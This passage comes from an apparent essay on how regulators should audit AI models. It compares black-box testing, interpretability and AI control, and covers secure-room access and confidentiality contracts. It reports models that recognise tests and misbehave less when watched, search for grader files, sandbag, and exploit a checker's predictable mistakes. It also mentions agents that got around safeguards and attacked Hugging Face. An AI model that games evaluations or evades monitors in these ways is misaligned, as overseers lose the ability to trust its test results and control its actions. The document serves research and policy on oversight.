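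Working in a secure room on the provider's premises reduces that risk. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and have read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. An AI company could provide the laptops, ban personal devices and check the auditor's notes before they leave the building. These measures make bulk copying difficult, but the auditor loses time to travel and supervision and may not be able to use familiar tools. An auditor who depends on the provider's computers also needs enough capacity on them. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which METR said helped greatly with the analysis.

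Auditors still remember what they have seen after they leave the room, so providers also rely on contracts. A non-disclosure agreement gives the provider a legal remedy if an auditor reveals secrets, and a cooling-off period stops the auditor from going straight to work for a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have supervised. Such terms may deter experts who could earn more elsewhere.

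A court may order a company to disclose a report even if a contract makes it confidential. For example, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The risk of such orders may make companies reluctant to share documents with auditors.

Contracts can also prevent an auditor from publishing. Charnock and colleagues mention the option of an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. If companies used such clauses to bury bad results, the public would see mostly favourable reports, and even an honest favourable report would be weaker evidence that a model was safe.

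## Should auditors treat a model as a black box or take it apart?

Deep access takes a provider's time and puts its secrets at risk, so a regulator who demands it should have reason to expect a better audit. Google has argued that testing a system's inputs and outputs is a better check than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues, like Apollo Research, argue that auditors need to look inside the model. Researchers in a field called AI control prefer to assume that the model is untrustworthy and to secure the system around it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using understandable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they work as well as opaque ones.

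### Judging a model by its behaviour

A model affects people only through its outputs. An applicant loses a loan because the lender's model outputs a refusal, regardless of how the network computed it. If all of the model's decisions are accurate and fair, its internal workings harm nobody.

Behavioural tests also work on any kind of decision-maker. An auditor can send the same 400 applications to a formula, a neural network and a human loan officer and compare the results. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* proposes using the existing process as the benchmark, so an AI system has to do at least as well as the people it replaces but doesn't have to be perfect. But it says a less accurate system may be acceptable for medical screening in a crisis, when there aren't enough doctors, and a more accurate one may be unacceptable if it does much worse for some groups.

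Finally, behavioural results need little interpretation. Two auditors who count 120 approvals out of 200 will agree on the number, even if they disagree about what a feature in a sparse autoencoder represents.

In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call the claim unsubstantiated. In its recommendations, Google argues that source code may reveal little about why a system made a decision, and that disclosing it could help people exploit the system.

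Google has a point about code, because the program that runs a neural network can be short and shared by many different models, whose behaviour depends mostly on their weights. But this isn't an argument against giving auditors the weights, activations and gradients. Google also wants audits to include more than queries. It recommends that audits before release concentrate on how a company manages risk, and that companies keep records for investigating serious incidents.

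Trade associations were still objecting to source-code access in 2026, mainly because of confidentiality. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) warns that draft EU rules would let third parties see too much of the evidence in a case, possibly including source code. BSA, which represents software companies, raised concerns about the scope of the Commission's power to request access. These objections concern the risks of access, which secure rooms and restricted interfaces can reduce, and don't show that auditors would learn nothing from it.

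Casper and colleagues object that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them and leave the biased reasoning in place. A defender of behavioural testing can reply that auditors should keep their queries secret, and that biased reasoning does no harm if it never changes a decision. The second reply works only if the tests cover the situations in which the bias would change a decision.

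People may also want to know why a model refused them. Google answers that human decision-makers often don't have to explain themselves, and that when they do, they may leave out factors or be unaware of their own biases. This is true, but a bank's loan officers have different biases, whereas a single model repeats the same flaw in every branch. The bank can also inspect the model's neurons, which it can't do with its loan officers.

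### Looking inside

Casper and colleagues note that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and the results depend on their guesses. Gradient-based searches often produce text that looks like gibberish but makes a language model misbehave. Neither a person nor a black-box search would be likely to try it.

A black-box auditor also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from a filter that blocks the model's answer. The auditor then learns little about how the model would behave without the filter, for example if someone stole the weights.

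The next premise is that laws and affected people demand reasons for a model's outputs. Casper and colleagues cite a report by NIST, the US standards agency, that requires an explanation to reflect the actual reason for an output or the system's actual process, so an explanation that merely fits the outputs isn't enough. Knowing the reason for a failure also helps developers fix it. A developer who knows only that an input causes a failure can train the model on that example, but the underlying flaw may remain. Apollo Research, which contributed to the paper, sums up the argument in similar terms: seeing a model behave well is worth less than also knowing that it has the right reasons for doing so.

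Apollo Research's later case for inside access relies more on models' ability to recognise tests. Hobbhahn, its chief executive, reports that models have searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research in collaboration with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Recognising a test therefore nearly halved the measured misbehaviour in the first comparison, although a rate of 13.2% would still have alerted an auditor.

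Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the model's full written reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and its activations. If a developer uses steering to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same.

The o3 experiment supports some of these requests more than others. The researchers edited the model's text, which requires more control than an ordinary chat window gives but not access to activations. The argument for access to activations is that a model may suspect it is being tested without writing this down, and nobody can edit an unwritten suspicion out of its reasoning. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%. The 6.5% figure depends on how well Anthropic's tools read the activations.

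### Block's argument about identical behaviour

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour can't settle every question about the system. Two systems could respond identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because they process information differently.

To support this, Block imagined a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could discuss anything for an hour, but it would only be looking up replies. Block concluded that the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

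Nobody could build this machine, because the number of conversations is too large. Block replies that a behavioural definition of intelligence fails if such a machine is even conceivable. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with him on other grounds, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

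For many audits, the difference Block describes doesn't matter. If a lender claims only that its model approves equal shares of two groups, two models with identical answers are equally fair by that measure. But the difference matters if the claim is about why a model gives its answers. In a later essay, Block notes that the same arm movements could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. The law can similarly distinguish deliberately excluding an ethnic group from following a rule that happens to exclude it.

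The difference can also matter if the model's use changes. The two lenders described earlier have models that give identical answers, although only one estimates the ethnic make-up of postcodes. If both lenders expanded to another city, the plain postcode rule would affect nobody there, while the other model could start refusing whole neighbourhoods. An auditor who had seen inside both models could have predicted this.

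Apollo Research noted in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was falling in the most capable language models. The models might have become better aligned, or just better at doing whatever they predict their graders will reward. Apollo's research found that the reinforcement learning that developers use for their products increases reward-seeking. An aligned model and a reward-seeking one could get the same test score but behave differently when no grader is involved.

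### Does interpretability work well enough?

The case for looking inside a model depends on whether auditors can understand what they find. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called for much more work on interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the reasoning behind such calls in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025): a deceptive AI could tell its examiners whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder.

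Nanda used to agree that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable. He now calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because interpretability shares the flaws cited against behavioural tests. Its tools also make errors, and finding no sign of deception in a network doesn't prove that none exists. One reader of his essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round this by running only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models that they address.

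Nanda expects neither approach to give highly reliable protection against an AI far more intelligent than people, unless there is a breakthrough. He defines highly reliable as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommends combining methods that fail in different ways. Suppose behavioural tests and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models. Only 4% escape both if the misses are independent, but 20% still escape if both methods miss the same models.

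Nanda's behavioural methods include editing a model's reasoning, setting traps, and questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies. A reader objected that such methods may look better in research than in practice. The reader argued that companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a commercial model's answers may reveal less than its internals. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had chosen methods that might work despite this.

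Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical of taking models apart. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might take up a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If an explanation that short captured everything important, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. It would also tend to leave out unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

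A defender can reply that auditors seldom need to explain a whole model. An auditor could describe the lender's postcode rule in one line, however large the network is. But the auditor would have to find the rule first, and a summary of the network's general behaviour would probably omit it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision, but its results barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components that performed one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, but those components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple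 baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

From this record, they conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Auditors have since found that some internal tools help in particular tests, although many don't, so that conclusion is too strong. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that successes are increasing quickly, but acknowledges that the field often meets with scepticism or dismissal.

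Hendrycks and Hiscott still want auditors to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many units, for example with steering vectors. This also requires access to activations. They disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers about whether to start from small components or broad patterns, so a regulator couldn't use their article to justify giving auditors only black-box access.

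Nanda has moved in a similar direction. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he called himself a convert to probes, a simple technique that he said actually works. By December, his team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It now chooses tasks that let it measure progress towards a specific safety goal. He cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

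During 2026, Apollo Research extended its argument from a model's internals to its training. In September, it argued that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which it traces to much earlier in development. If so, even a thorough examination of the final model's weights could come too late.

### Securing the system around the model

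Safety engineers often use parts they can't fully verify. They assume such a part might do anything, then surround it with simpler parts they can check. In some experimental aircraft, for example, a simple, well-understood controller takes over if a complex one brings the plane too close to its safe limits.

Google recommends similar measures for AI, but not as a complete alternative to testing. A factory can put a physical barrier between robots and workers, and a programmer can add hard limits that block any action outside a safe range. Engineers can also list each way a component could fail, how likely and how harmful each failure would be, and what would prevent it. The European aviation safety agency has worked with the company Daedalean on applying this kind of analysis to neural networks.

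AI control applies the idea to models that might work against their users. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research set out this approach in *AI Control* (2023), which asks whether safeguards would hold even if a model deliberately tried to defeat them. The auditor then needs to know what the model can do and whether every harmful action must pass through a safeguard, but not whether the model is trustworthy.

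The lender could add a short program that calculates the original formula and sends an application to staff whenever the formula approves it but the model rejects it. An auditor can read this program and confirm that no rejection bypasses it. The hidden rule then can't automatically reject a well-paid applicant. This holds for applications nobody has tested, and would hold even if the model behaved differently during tests. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, but does need the surrounding code and details of how the lender runs it.

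This approach supports claims about specific actions, such as "the system can't transfer more than €1,000 without approval". It is much less useful when no simple rule can identify the harm. A short program can check the size of a payment but not whether medical advice is subtly wrong. The provider may then use a second model as a checker, but that model also needs an audit.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the main model's actions is harmful, and the checker misses 1% of harmful actions in tests. One harmful action should then get through in every 100,000 actions. But if the main model can predict the checker's mistakes and acts harmfully only when it expects the checker to miss it, the rate returns to 1 in 1,000. Human checkers have limits too, and Google warns that they may be tired or biased.

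Models may also find a way around the safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. To guard against this, control researchers have people or other models try to break the safeguards before release. If the testers use the audited model itself, the auditor has to allow for sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, perhaps by fine-tuning it first.

### Using only models that people can understand

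Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and the opaque one would be unnecessary. Someone who receives an explanation that is right 90% of the time can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10%.

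Her second premise is that opaque models often aren't more accurate when the data consists of meaningful fields, such as age or income. One of her examples uses the same Florida data as ProPublica's study of COMPAS. A short list of rules predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check them by hand and notice a mistyped number of offences.

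She therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. By that standard, the lender should use the formula, because it gives nearly the same answers as the network. Anyone who wanted to add the postcode rule would then have to write it where an auditor could read it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued in a 2001 article that complex, opaque methods can be far more powerful than neat formulas. Rudin finds support in the same article, where Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues that when there are many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

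Google objects that requiring a detailed explanation of every outcome would leave developers with only very basic techniques, such as fixed decision trees. Rudin's proposal is less restrictive, because it applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as a black box. An interpretable model can still be unfair. The rules about arrests treat young men differently from young women, and previous offences partly reflect where the police patrol. With an interpretable model, though, a court can see these choices and reject them.

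The argument is much harder to apply to language models, because nobody has built an interpretable model that reads and writes as well as they do. Their inputs are long sequences of words whose meaning depends on context, rather than a few fields with fixed meanings. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who makes a similar point about images when he says that programmers would have solved the problem of identifying a pedestrian long ago if simple rules could do it.

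A lender could use a language model to extract income and years of employment from an applicant's documents, then use a formula to make the decision. Anyone could check the decision from those two numbers. The lender would still need to test whether the language model misreads some people's documents more often than others'. For tasks such as summarising medical notes, it may be impossible to split the work this way, leaving a hospital to choose between an opaque model and its existing staff.

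Amodei also sees opacity as a reason to keep AI out of some decisions, including assessments that the law requires to be explainable. But he hopes that interpretability research will eventually allow AI to be used for these decisions, whereas Rudin recommends starting with a model that doesn't need explaining.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers can check, such as how much a model's behaviour changes when it no longer detects that it is being tested, or whether an auditor finds more with a probe than without one. To test Rudin's second premise, they can train an interpretable model on the same data and compare the two models' accuracy. The answers may differ between models and tasks, so a result for o3 or for Florida's arrest records may not hold for others.

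Other disputes are about how much evidence is enough, even when auditors agree on the test results. If 30,000 random tests turn up no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 failure in 10,000. Among a million loan applications, that would mean at most 100 wrong decisions, which the lender could reconsider. The same limit would be unacceptable for a system that could shut down a hospital's computers, so an auditor might accept the loan system and reject the hospital one on the same test results.

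People also disagree about what to assume when the evidence is incomplete. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI developers to plan as though mechanistic interpretability will fail. Google would compare an AI system with the process it replaces, while Casper and colleagues are more concerned with its worst possible behaviour.

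The outcome of an audit can depend on who has the burden of proof. A regulator who must prove that the lender's model contains a hidden rule needs only one well-chosen pair of applications. But if the lender must prove that the model contains no hidden rule, it has to test every relevant combination of inputs or open the model to the auditor.
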